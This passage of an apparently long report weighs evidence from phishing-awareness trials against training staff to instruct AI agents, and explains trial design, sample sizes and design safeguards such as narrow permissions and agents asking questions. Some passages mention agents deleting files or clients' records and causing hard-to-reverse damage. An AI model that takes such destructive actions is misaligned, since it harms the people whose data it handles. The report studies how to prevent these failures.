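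The model may matter more than any of these choices. *Educating future engineers about LLMs* (2026) describes workshops in which 18.7% of students' prompts for one task produced a penalty-free result with a non-reasoning model, compared with 55.7% with a reasoning model. Students wrote separate prompts for each model, so practice may explain part of the difference. Most of the trials above used models that are now several generations old, so the gains may differ with the agents a firm uses today.

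## What phishing-awareness training has achieved

No published trial has counted agent failures after a course in writing instructions, but employers have spent decades training staff not to fall for phishing. Phishing is the use of deceptive emails to make people click a harmful link, open a harmful attachment or give away a password. Researchers have tested anti-phishing training on tens of thousands of employees during ordinary work, and measured their behavior as well as their knowledge.

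Employers usually combine several methods. Annual courses, mostly online, explain common threats in videos and check understanding with a quiz. In simulated phishing, the employer sends staff a harmless fake phishing email and records who clicks. In embedded phishing training, the link in the fake email also opens a page that tells employees about their mistake and explains how to spot such emails. Telling a user to write a better instruction just after an agent has failed relies on the same idea, that people learn best right after an error.

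Simulated phishing is now routine. Campus Technology's *Phishing Report Emphasizes Importance of Building a Security Culture* (2026) describes data from the security company Fortra on 14 million recipients of simulated phishing emails. The click rate was 5.42%, and only 10.5% of users reported the message.

### Why the early results looked good

Much of the early research took place in laboratories, where volunteers, often students, sorted real emails from fake ones, took a lesson and tried again. Their scores usually rose. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) suggests this was because the volunteers had come to take part in training and often spent several minutes on it (15 in one study), whereas employees have other work to do. A laboratory test also prompts people to look for fake emails, which ordinary work does not.

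Quiz scores have the same weakness. A 2024 Leiden University meta-analysis of 69 studies, cited by the trade news site Cybersecurity Dive, found that training significantly improved knowledge and attitudes but barely changed behaviour. A separate review by the Leiden team found that many studies had not measured behaviour, only what people intended to do or how they felt about security.

Some workplace studies measured behaviour and found that clicks fell over time, but they had no untrained group for comparison. A comparison group matters because the click rate depends heavily on the lure, the story in the fake email. At UC San Diego Health, 30.8% of recipients clicked on a message about vacation policy, but only 1.8% clicked on one about an Outlook password. An employer that sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June could report a 94% fall in clicks even if nobody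 had learned anything.

Slides from NIST, the US standards agency, show a similar spread in click rates, from 3.2% to 49.3%. Dameff (2025), one of the UC San Diego researchers, says in a presentation of their results, *Pwning Phishing Training Through Scientific Lure Crafting*, that "whoever controls the lures, controls the failure rate."

### The trial at UC San Diego Health

Ho and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing trained and untrained people who received the same emails. Their trial covered 19,789 full-time employees, from doctors and nurses to finance staff, over eight monthly rounds in 2023. Each employee received one simulated email a month from a set of ten. The hospital system randomly assigned everyone to one of five groups, which determined what they saw if they clicked:

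- an error page that did not mention phishing (the control group)
- a static page of general tips
- a static page that pointed out the warning signs in the email they had just clicked on
- a question-and-answer exercise about a general example
- a question-and-answer exercise about the email they had just clicked on

The table gives the click rates for seven of the ten lures.

| Lure | No training | Four training groups |
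|---|---|---|
| Outlook password | 1.6% | 1.5–2.4% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.0–1.3% |
| Enrolment for benefits | 9.0% | 6.7–7.0% |
| Building evacuation | 11.7% | 8.3–9.3% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 16.4–20.1% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 26.9–27.4% |
| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 29.9–32.0% |

Across all ten lures, trained employees clicked about 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones, a small but statistically significant benefit. If every lure counts equally, the click rate was 13.8% without training and 12.0% with it, a relative reduction of about 12%. UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* says that training reduced the likelihood of clicking by 2%, which makes the absolute reduction sound relative. No training format was consistently the best.

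The lure affected clicks far more than the training did. Per 1,000 employees, training reduced clicks by an average of about 17 per email, while changing the lure from the Outlook password to the vacation policy added about 290. Over the eight months, 56% of the staff clicked at least once. Hundreds of them avoided seven emails before clicking on the eighth, and they had received no embedded training until then because only people who click receive it.

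All employees also had to take an annual security course. Ho and colleagues found that people who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who were more than a year out of date. This is weaker evidence than the comparison of the five groups, because everyone had taken the course at some point. If it had given them all a permanent benefit, the results would look the same. However, earlier studies found that such knowledge fades within months, so a useful course should have produced some difference.

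One likely reason for the small effect of embedded training is that few people read it. Employees completed only 24% of sessions, and over half of sessions ended within 10 seconds. The timing software recorded no time for 37% to 51% of sessions, depending on the format, although browsers that block the software may account for some of these. Employees completed 23% of first sessions and 24% of later ones, so they did not seem to be tired of the lessons.

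### Whether the lesson helped those who finished it

One result seems to support making people finish lessons they would otherwise ignore. Among employees who received the interactive exercises, those who had completed at least one had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later phishing email than those who had completed none. At a click rate of 12%, that would mean a fall to about 10%.

But the researchers did not choose who finished. People patient enough to answer every question in a security exercise may also read emails more carefully. If so, they would click on phishing links less often even if the exercise taught them nothing, and making impatient colleagues finish it would not make them read more carefully.

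Ho and colleagues give a reason to think the exercise taught something. If finishers were simply more careful people, those who finished the static pages should also have done better than those who didn't finish them, but they did not. This argument has some force. However, a reader can finish a static page by scrolling to the bottom and pressing a button, while the interactive version requires an answer to every question, so different kinds of people may have finished each one. Ho and colleagues accept that the question is open.

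Selection may also explain an apparently harmful result. Each additional static lesson an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking later. Only people who click repeatedly can complete several lessons, so employees who completed more of them may already have been more susceptible. The researchers adjusted for previous clicks, which reduces this problem but may not remove it. However, they saw no such pattern with the interactive exercises, so it remains possible that the static pages did harm.

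### What happens when training is compulsory

Rozema and Davis (2025), in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, tested compulsory training at a US financial technology firm. They randomly assigned employees to video lectures with a quiz, to the same lectures followed by interactive exercises, or to no training until after the test. Each of the 12,511 people who completed the study received one simulated phishing email within three months. Neither course had a significant effect on how often people clicked or reported the email. Click rates again rose with the difficulty of the lure, from 7.0% for easy emails to 15.0% for hard ones.

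The result counts against the idea that training fails only because people skip it. But the untrained group, with only 462 people, was too small to show that the courses had no effect. With a click rate of about 10%, the comparison has a margin of error of nearly 3 percentage points in either direction, so the study could easily have missed a benefit as large as the 1.7 points found at UC San Diego Health. Rozema and Davis had to keep the group small because the firm required annual training for most staff.

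*Does Phishing Training Work?*, a poster that appears to describe an earlier part of the same project with about 4,000 employees, found that interactive training increased reporting by 37%. The full sample showed no significant increase.

Compulsory training has not clearly helped the people who click most often. In a 2019 study of more than 5,400 healthcare employees, described by Cybersecurity Dive, people who had clicked on at least five simulated phishing emails had to take a course. The course made little difference, and they remained more likely to click than their colleagues. Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024), in *Content, Nudges and Incentives*, also found no significant benefit from compulsory training for employees who had failed two tests. But their key comparison included only about 20 people who had failed twice and faced compulsory training, so it is weak evidence by itself.

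*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable recent result. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 European companies with the same owner through 2024. Anyone who fell for a simulated email had to complete a short lesson before returning to normal work. Within six months, employees fell for the emails half as often.

Tóth and colleagues describe no untrained group, so it is unclear how much of this fall was due to the lessons. They used 31 different emails, with success rates from 0% to 36%, so a change in the mixture could have produced a large fall. The fall may also reflect the holidays that the companies required staff to take in July and August, when people handled less email, or the annual course and general security sessions that staff attended in June and October.

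### Harm, reminders and the design of the lesson

Embedded training seems to have made employees more susceptible to phishing in another large trial. Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun (2021), in *Phishing in Organizations*, sent eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months to each of 14,733 employees of a company with logistics, finance and transport businesses. Half of the employees saw a training page if they fell for an email, but reading it was optional.

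The training group clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks) and the control group on about 5.2% (3,087 clicks). The training group also took dangerous actions, such as submitting a password, 27% more often. The difference was too large to attribute to chance.

A false sense of security may be the cause. In a survey after the trial, 43% of the respondents who remembered the training page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% took it as a sign that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the survey, so these figures suggest this explanation but don't establish it.

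A small change to the email program worked much better in the same trial. A third of the employees saw a short warning above each simulated email, a third saw a more detailed one, and a third saw none. The short warning reduced clicks by 64% and the detailed one by 67%, with no significant difference between them. The company put these warnings only on simulated emails, so some employees may have learned that a warning meant a test. Real warnings also appear on harmless messages, so people may be more likely to ignore the warnings.

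Lain and colleagues then investigated which part of embedded training has an effect when it has one. In a 2024 experiment, they sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks. After failing a test, some employees immediately saw a training page. Others received an email the next morning with no lesson, only a warning that a second failure would lead to compulsory training. The control group received neither. The table covers employees who submitted their login details at least once.

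| Response to a failed test | Submitted details to two emails | Submitted details to all three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 14.0% | 1.5% |

The lesson and the warning email were both significantly better than no response, and Lain and colleagues found no significant difference between the two in how often people submitted their details. The warning email was better at preventing repeated clicks. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes from the reminder rather than the lesson. But the warning email also went to the employee's manager, so some people may have been more careful because they feared the consequences. The researchers did not test a reminder without a lesson or a threat.

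Interviews with 25 of the employees support the idea that attention was the problem. Most of those who had failed at least twice remembered the training page but had not read it, often because they were busy. The few who had read it said they already knew the advice, though they had fallen for all three emails. One of them described clicking on links as simply a way of working.

Reminders may also explain why this experiment found a benefit and the earlier one found harm. Emails came every few weeks in this experiment but were further apart in the earlier one, so the effect of each reminder could have worn off before the next one arrived. Knowledge also fades. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a 2020 study found that people were still better at recognising phishing four months after training, but not after six. Ho and colleagues cite another study in which the improvement disappeared after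 one month.

The design of the lesson may matter too. *Research Note—Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a US university sent to 19,341 faculty and staff between 2016 and 2020. Employees who clicked on one email clicked on the next 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who had not. Most of this gap reflected lasting differences between people, but the researchers estimate that clicking and seeing the training page raised the chance of clicking next time by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points.

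Pages that explained how to report suspicious emails, or that discussed the emotions and mental shortcuts that phishing relies on, largely eliminated this increase. Pages that marked the warning signs on a copy of the email made it slightly larger. Employees who engaged with a page were also more likely to click again than those who dismissed it. Hydari and colleagues suggest that some people may become bolder after making a mistake that has no consequences.

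These findings about design are tentative because each campaign had its own email and page, which makes their effects hard to separate. The study also could not compare training with no training, because everyone who clicked saw a page.

### What defenders of the training reply

Ross Lazerowitz of Mirage Security, in an objection repeated in Sophos' *Phake phishing*, criticised the UC San Diego trial for measuring only clicks, covering one organisation, and not considering the quality of the training. Ho and colleagues did compare four training formats, but all used one supplier's material, and the researchers did not study whether trained employees reported phishing faster.

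In *Beyond the Click* (Dawkins and Haney, 2026), a NIST discussion, three experts from academia and industry consider why many training programmes fail to change behaviour, how to measure success meaningfully, and how organisations can become more resilient. Resilience matters because somebody will eventually click a phishing link, and reporting it quickly can still protect everyone else.

Reporting seems to be useful. In the 2021 study by Lain and colleagues, about 10% of the reports of simulated emails arrived within five minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. They estimate that if 100 employees received the same phishing email, 8 to 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. The security team could then remove the email before most people had opened it. At the financial technology firm, Rozema and Davis looked at each combination of email and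 training group and found that a report came before the first click in 36% to 55% of cases.

Rozema and Davis found that training neither increased reporting nor improved its timing. In the 2024 experiment, the promise of chocolate did not increase reporting either. An easy reporting button, with a reply to those who use it, may help. In the 2021 study, employees who learned that they had correctly reported a malicious email later reported more than other reporters did, although they may have been more alert to begin with.

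Another defence of training is that most programmes are too infrequent and too dull. *The Wall Street Journal got it wrong*, published by the phishing-training company Hoxhunt, accepts that annual courses and punitive tests do little, but claims that organisations with frequent, relevant and interactive training reduce failure rates to about 1.5%. Without a control group and a fixed set of emails, that figure is weak evidence that the training works, because click rates also depend on the email. At UC San Diego Health, employees with no embedded training clicked on the Outlook password email only 1.6% of the time.

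The argument for frequent simulations is more plausible if they serve as reminders rather than lessons. In CISO Series' *Should You Phish Your Employees or Not?*, security practitioners compare them to fire drills, which let people practise what to do without tricking them into believing there is a fire. Lain and colleagues suggest going further, with emails that are labelled as tests and ask the recipient to practise reporting, but they did not evaluate this idea.

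No trial can rule out that a much better course exists. Ho and colleagues mention live instructors who respond to each person's misunderstandings, but doubt that employers could afford them for everyone. They recommend spending on technical protection instead, such as sign-in methods that a fake website cannot easily exploit.

### How far the comparison extends to instruction writing

The phishing trials are most useful to employers as evidence of whether people apply their training during ordinary work, which trials of instruction-writing courses have hardly measured. They are much weaker evidence of whether a course can teach the skill in the first place. The closest parallel to a scheduled course in instruction writing is the compulsory training at the financial technology firm. A page that opens after a click is less comparable because people can close it in seconds, whereas a scheduled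 course would at least require them to attend.

Inattention could weaken both phishing training and training in writing instructions. An office manager who knows the rule but forgets it at the end of a busy day would gain little from hearing it again. The Leiden analysis also found a gap between knowledge and behaviour, so trials in which people know that someone will mark their prompts may not show how they write prompts in everyday work.

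Instruction training also resembles phishing training in that its effects fade, which is a reason not to rely on a single course. The programming students who had the longest lesson kept less than half of their immediate gain after six weeks. But a short reminder helped students in that trial much less than a full lesson did, even six weeks later, whereas the warning email in the phishing experiment worked at least as well as the training page. A likely explanation is that most employees already know the advice about suspicious links, while many people have never learned what to tell an agent. Instruction courses may therefore have more to teach, though people still have to remember to apply what they learn.

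Rare, severe events are hard to prevent with either kind of training. If an attacker sends the same email to 20 employees and needs only one of them to click, the chance of success is about 95% without training and 92% with it. This assumes the average click rates from UC San Diego Health and that each person acts independently. A 12% relative reduction in clicks therefore reduces the attacker's chance of success by only 3%.

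An agent with permission to delete a shared database creates a similar risk, because one careless instruction among thousands could be enough to delete it. But most agent failures mainly affect the task in which they occur, so a 12% fall in those failures would cut the time spent repairing them by roughly 12%. The comparison with phishing is therefore a strong argument against relying on training to prevent disasters, but a weaker one against using it to reduce everyday mistakes.

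Instruction training has an advantage over phishing-awareness training because no adversary is trying to defeat it. Phishing attackers can change their lures when employees learn to recognise the old ones. Office tasks do not change in this way, so a good habit, such as naming the right folder, should stay useful for longer. Attackers can plant harmful text in a web page or file that an agent reads, but a course in writing instructions would not prevent this because the user does not write that text.

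Frequent practice could make training either more or less useful for people who use agents. Employees in the hospital trial received one simulated phishing email a month, whereas someone who uses an agent may write several instructions a day. Agent users therefore have more chances to apply a lesson before they forget it, and they can often see straight away that a report has the wrong columns or covers the wrong month. But people who get such quick feedback may improve without a course, which would leave less for the course to add. They don't get this feedback when damage goes unnoticed, such as when an agent deletes a file that nobody misses for months.

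Training should also be easier to apply when writing an instruction than when spotting a fake email. Phishing emails arrive while people are busy with other work and have no particular reason to be suspicious. A person writing an instruction has already stopped to think about the task and can keep a checklist beside the text box.

In other ways, writing good instructions is harder than spotting phishing. A phishing email usually contains warning signs, but rereading an instruction doesn't reveal what is missing. Good instructions also take extra time on every task, while ignoring a suspicious email takes none. Training is therefore more likely to help people include details they already know but forget to mention, such as a cut-off date, than facts they would have to look up.

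## How to test a training programme on agent failures

An organisation can test whether its course works by comparing how often agents fail for trained and untrained staff during ordinary work. Quiz scores and staff confidence do not measure this. METR (2026) reports that experienced programmers in its early-2025 trial took 19% longer over their tasks when they could use AI tools, although, according to Fortune, they had expected to work faster.

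### Recording failures and their causes

The organisation should write down what counts as a failure before the trial starts, including the awkward cases. *SWE-chat* reports that in the 50 coding sessions with the lowest success ratings, the user had often interrupted the agent before it produced anything useful. The agent may have gone wrong, or the user may have changed their mind, so the definition has to include a rule for counting such sessions.

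Trained staff may notice and report more failures than untrained staff, which would make a good course look harmful. Checking a random sample of everyone's tasks is safer than waiting for complaints. For each task, the organisation needs the full instruction, any later messages, the command log and a short note from the user about what they wanted.

Two people who don't know which users took the course should then independently sort the failures by cause. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a study of conversations with an AI agent, used a procedure that would suit this. Two coders labelled the same 40 messages, compared their answers and revised their labelling guide where they had disagreed. They then separately labelled a fresh sample, so that their measured agreement did not depend on cases they had already discussed.

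Raw agreement can be misleading when one cause is rare. Suppose two raters decide whether missing information caused each of 100 failures. Both say no to 85 and yes to 5, and they disagree about 10, so they agree 90% of the time. But each says yes to only 10%, so they would agree on 82% by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

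Kappa measures agreement between raters, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The cause of a failure is hard to judge even with practice. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, two researchers spent three rounds refining their categories and still agreed on the cause in only 65% of a sample of 100 cases. The main result of a trial should therefore be the total number of failures. The causes can help explain a change in that total, because if the course works as intended, failures from missing information should drop more than the rest.

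### Assigning staff by chance

A trial of training has to randomly assign whole users or whole teams, because people cannot set aside what they learned for some tasks. METR could randomise by task in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025) because it was testing access to AI, and a simulated coin flip decided whether a programmer could use it on each task.

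Assigning users individually gives more units to compare, but trained staff may pass on what they learned to untrained colleagues. If a fifth of the untrained group picked up the whole course this way, the measured effect would shrink by a fifth, and the trial would need about 1.56 times as many people (1/0.8²). Assigning whole teams reduces this leakage, but members of a team do similar work, so each extra member adds less information. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* (Hemming and Taljaard, 2023) recommends assigning the smallest practical unit, because allowing for leakage often requires fewer extra participants than assigning groups does.

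They also recommend enrolling participants before teams are randomly assigned. Otherwise, a manager who knows that a team will get the course may enrol its keenest members. The phishing trial by Rozema and Davis randomly assigned people within each department, so every group had a similar mix of jobs. The analysis should count everyone in the group they were assigned to, including people who skipped the course, because those who finish it may be more careful to begin with.

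### Keeping the comparison fair

Both groups need the same agent with the same permissions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* lists what to hold fixed in any comparison, including the model version, its settings, the tools, the harness and the program that grades the results. If the supplier updates the model during the trial, both groups should switch on the same day. An employer should also wait until the trial ends before rewarding trained staff with broader permissions, which would give their agents more ways to do damage.

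Graders should rate each task as easy, medium or hard without knowing who did it. Rozema and Davis had two security staff rate each phishing email independently, with a third to help settle disagreements. In a trial of instruction writing, the graders should rate the task rather than the user's wording, because a vague instruction can make an easy task look hard.

The organisation should count failures soon after the course and again after about six months, since students in an earlier trial lost over half of their gain within six weeks. The untrained group has to wait until after the second count to take the course, so that it can still serve as a comparison.

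Time matters as much as failures. If training lowers the failure rate from 20% to 18%, and each failure takes 30 minutes to repair, it saves an hour per 100 tasks. But if trained staff spend an extra minute on every instruction, they spend 100 minutes to save 60. The course saves time only if the extra care takes less than 36 seconds per task, before counting the hours spent in class. The concern is realistic because 14 of the 15 developers trained by Mehra and colleagues said they spent more time writing prompts afterwards.

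Hours can be hard to measure, however. METR found that programmers struggled to report their time when they worked on something else while an agent ran. The relevant figure is the time a person spends writing instructions and checking and repairing the agent's work, not the time the agent takes.

### How many people a trial needs

Rutterford, Copas and Eldridge (2015), in *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, give a standard formula for comparing two rates. If every task were independent, the number of tasks needed in each group would be

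N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

P₁ is the failure rate without training and P₂ is the rate with it. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, which means that a useless course would still appear to make a difference in one trial out of 20. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, which means that a trial would detect a real effect of the chosen size four times out of five. For a fall from 20% to 18%,

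N = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1476) / 0.0004 ≈ 6,030 tasks per group

But tasks by the same person are not independent. Some people write better instructions or have easier jobs, so 30 tasks from one user reveal less than one task from each of 30 users. The intra-user correlation measures this similarity as the share of all variation in outcomes that comes from differences between users. It is 0 if one person's tasks are no more alike than anyone else's, and 1 if all of a person's tasks turn out the same way. The formula corrects for it by multiplying N by the design effect:

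design effect = 1 + (tasks per user − 1) × correlation = 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9

With 30 tasks per user and a correlation of 0.1, each group needs about 23,500 tasks, or 784 users. Both numbers depend strongly on the size of the effect.

| Fall in the failure rate | Tasks per group if independent | Users per group, with 30 tasks each and a correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 18.8% | 17,020 | 2,213 |
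| 20% to 18% | 6,030 | 784 |
| 20% to 16% | 1,440 | 188 |
| 20% to 10% | 196 | 26 |

The fall to 18.8% comes from the invented shares at the start of this report. A fall to 16% would match, in relative terms, the improvement students showed minutes after a lesson in prompting, so an employer should not count on it in daily work.

The figure of 784 users depends on an assumed correlation of 0.1. A correlation of 0.05 would reduce it to about 490, while 0.2 would raise it to about 1,370. The correlation may not be small in real coding sessions. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, 51.9% of sessions that followed a troubled session in the same project also had trouble, compared with 33.6% of the others. That implies a correlation of roughly 0.18 between neighbouring sessions, though sessions further apart are probably less alike. An organisation can estimate its own correlation from a month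 of records before the course.

Collecting more tasks from the same people helps little. With 300 tasks per user instead of 30, the trial would need 621 users per group instead of 784. It would need more users if some people use agents far more than others. Hemming and Taljaard suggest adding 25% to allow for this, which raises 784 to 980. Measuring everyone's failure rate before the course can reduce the number, because the analysis can then account for differences that already existed.

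Few employers have 1,568 people who regularly use agents. A firm with 100 in each group could reliably detect only a fall from 20% to about 14.6% or lower. If the firm found no significant difference, the course might still have had a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

### Errors too rare to count in ordinary work

The calculation becomes hopeless for the failures that employers fear most. Suppose an agent makes a destructive error once in 10,000 tasks and training halves the rate:

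N = 7.84 × (0.0001 + 0.00005) / 0.00005² ≈ 470,000 tasks per group

That is before any correction for tasks by the same user. In the trial with 784 users per group, we would expect two or three such errors in the untrained group and about one in the trained group, a difference that could easily arise by chance. The invented rate is plausible. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found 11 cases of damage that was hard to reverse in 20,574 sessions, although it could find only cases that developers complained about in the conversation.

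Severe failures therefore have to be studied in a sandbox, a sealed copy of the working environment where researchers can plant hazards, such as an old folder that holds the only copy of a client's records. If agents with untrained users caused accidents with these hazards in 14% of runs, about the rate in one earlier benchmark when the user stated no limits, a trial could detect a drop to 7% with about 300 runs per group, before the same correction. The sandbox would show whether trained users prevent such accidents, but not how many the course would prevent in real work, because the researchers decide how often the hazards appear.

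### A cheaper test that replays instructions

An organisation can also use a sandbox to test ordinary failures without watching hundreds of people at work. It still assigns staff to training randomly, but then asks both groups to write instructions for the same tasks. It runs each instruction many times on the same agent, restoring the files to their original state before every run. If eighty people wrote ten instructions each, running all 800 instructions ten times would take 8,000 runs and cost $800 at ten cents a run.

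*StudentEval* (Babe, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent from code generation. It collected 1,749 prompts that 80 beginning programmers had written for 48 problems, and generated 200 answers to each. With smaller models, nearly 10% of the prompts that had worked for the student succeeded less than a fifth of the time. Judging those students by a single run would have overstated their skill.

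Agents are just as unpredictable. *WatchPoint* (2026) compared two identical runs of 980 web-development tasks, with the model's randomness setting at zero, and 11.5% of the tasks passed in one run and failed in the other. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 500-task test ten times for each of several agents. Each agent's best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, enough to hide the 2-point fall in the example above or produce one by chance.

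*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends running everything at least three times. Its author, Stephanie Jarmak, saw one setup beat another by 0.054 points, largely because of a single task, but the lead shrank to 0.0035 when she ran each setup three times. More runs can't replace more writers, though, because they only measure more precisely how agents perform on the same instructions. Lucchetti and colleagues used a regression that accounts for some prompts and problems being easier than others. A test of training should also account for differences between writers.

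The written brief for each task shouldn't list every requirement, because untrained writers could copy the list. The facts should be where staff would normally find them, in emails and old files, and the brief shouldn't mention any planted hazard.

Replaying instructions leaves out much of what users do. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites an analysis in which users pushed back against the agent's output in 41% of turns. In the paper's own study, 91% of the problems that researchers saw resolved needed such a correction. Someone who starts with a vague request but corrects the agent quickly would do badly in a replay even if they work well with agents in practice, so the test may exaggerate the benefit of training. It would also miss the benefit of a course that taught people to supervise agents or answer the agents' questions.

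A replay also doesn't show whether people apply the skill when they are busy, because participants know they are being tested. If the results are disappointing even under these favourable conditions, that is a good reason not to buy a course that teaches only the opening instruction. A promising result justifies a trial in ordinary work.

### Signs of a misleading result

The most common warning sign of an unreliable test is a reported fall in failures with no untrained group for comparison. Click rates in phishing tests can vary many times over depending on the email used, and agent failure rates also change for reasons unrelated to training. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* found that problems per user message declined between February 2025 and April 2026. An employer that ran a course halfway through that period could have seen failures fall even if the course taught nothing.

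A model upgrade during the trial could by itself reduce agent failures. If both groups receive the upgrade at the same time, the comparison between them is still fair, but the result combines the course's effect with the old model and its effect with the new one. If only the trained group receives it, the trial can't separate the effect of the course from that of the upgrade.

Results from volunteers can also mislead. People who sign up for a course may already be more interested in agents than those who don't, so a difference between the two groups may not be due to the teaching. Randomly assigning volunteers to take the course or not solves that problem, but the result may not apply to people who didn't volunteer. METR had this problem when it repeated its productivity trial in late 2025. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of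 participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. METR concluded that its estimate of AI's benefit was unreliable and probably too low, because the trial was missing the people and tasks with the most to gain.

A drop in agent failures after a course can come entirely from easier tasks. Suppose agents fail on 10% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones. If half the tasks are easy before the course, the overall failure rate is 20%. If 60% are easy in the months afterwards, the rate falls to 18% even if nobody writes better instructions. The mix of tasks may change with the season, or because trained staff stop giving agents the hard ones. Measuring failure rates separately for easy and hard tasks would reveal the shift, because neither rate would have changed.

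## Design changes that prevent the same failures

Few employers could run a trial with 784 users in each group, but many can change an agent's permissions in an afternoon. Design changes alter the agent, the screen where people write instructions, or the systems the agent can reach. These changes address different causes of failure, and each has drawbacks.

| Design change | How it works | Cause it addresses | Main cost |
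|---|---|---|---|
| Agent asks questions | The agent pauses to ask for a fact it can't find | Missing information | Interruptions |
| Request form | The user fills in the target and limits before work starts | Missing information | Extra time, even on simple tasks |
| Plan shown first | The agent lists its intended steps and waits | Missing information, model mistakes | Delay, and someone must read the plan |
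| Confirmation | The software pauses before an irreversible action | Model mistakes | People approve by habit |
| Narrow permissions | The agent's account can't touch what the task doesn't need | Unsafe surroundings | Some legitimate work gets blocked |
| Separate test and live systems | The agent works on a copy | Unsafe surroundings | Someone must maintain the copy |
| Backups out of reach | A different account keeps copies that the agent can't delete | Unsafe surroundings | Storage, and the loss of recent work |

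Several of these changes might have saved the former client's records in the backup example. A form could have included a field for which folders to tidy, a plan could have listed the client's file among those to delete, and an account without permission to delete could not have removed it. But narrow permissions reduce harm without helping the agent do the job. The folder would still have been untidy, and an employer that counts unfinished tasks as failures may see no improvement.

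### Agents often don't ask at the right time

Asking questions recovered much of the lost success in SWE-Clar and some of it in LHAW, but an agent can only ask about a gap it has noticed. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents notice such gaps, using 300 tasks in writing database queries or repairing software. Annotators removed or obscured three to five facts in each task. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who supplied a fact only when the question was about that fact.

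| Model | Database tasks solved, all facts given | Database tasks solved, agent could ask | Software tasks solved, all facts given | Software tasks solved, agent could ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The scores are low partly because the researchers kept only tasks that agents almost never solved without asking, and required an agent to resolve every gap to pass. An agent with an independent 80% chance of resolving each of four gaps would pass only 41% of the time (0.8⁴). Still, the models missed many of the gaps. Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of them in the database tasks and 35% in the software tasks, while GPT-5.4 resolved 23% and 27%. Stronger models have since replaced all four models tested.

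Many gaps become visible only after work has begun. Opus resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks when it could look at the database, but 11% when it could read only the task description. A form that users fill in beforehand, or a course that teaches them to write everything down at the start, will probably miss many of these gaps.

Some agents don't ask for missing information unless they are told to. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had a language model shorten 500 descriptions of software faults, and gave agents access to a simulated user who had the full versions. By default, the agents mostly asked nothing. When the researchers required them to ask, their success rates rose by up to 74% in relative terms. An employer could get some of this benefit from a standing instruction to ask, but most of the models were poor at telling complete descriptions from incomplete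 ones, so they might also ask unnecessary questions. Asking also helps little if the agent ignores the answer. Qwen 3 Coder sometimes searched the code for the files it needed to change even after the user had identified them.

Agents do better when the gap is visible in the request. *ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) took 750 short programming problems and made three versions of each, one without the goal, one without some technical requirements, and one with a vague term in place of a precise one. Over a conversation, GPT5-Coder recovered 95% of the missing requirements, taking an average of 1.5 exchanges with the user, compared with 2.4 for Qwen2.5-Coder. The problems were small, and the test scored the agents' questions instead of leaving the agents to decide mid-task whether to ask. Both differences from HiL-Bench probably make these results look better.

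### How developers teach agents to ask

An agent that asks fifty questions can take up more of a person's time than the task would, so a score for asking has to penalise useless questions. Trinh and colleagues combine recall, which is the share of gaps the agent resolves, with precision, which is the share of its questions that address a real gap:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

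An agent that resolves four of five gaps by asking 50 questions, only four of them relevant, has 80% recall, 8% precision and a score of 14.5%.

The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The model gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, with a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. After training on 120 tasks, it asked better questions and solved more of the 30 tasks kept out of training. A version trained only on database tasks also improved at software repairs, which suggests that the skill is partly general.

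Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which questions are worth asking. When they removed different kinds of information from reports of software faults, an agent's success rate over 700 cases fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. They estimated how much each kind mattered using Shapley values, which average the effect of adding one kind over the possible combinations of the others. Error information, such as the message a program displays when it crashes, had the largest average effect (0.18), followed by details of how to make the repair (0.10) and a description of the expected behaviour (0.06). The uncertainty ranges overlap, so this order is tentative.

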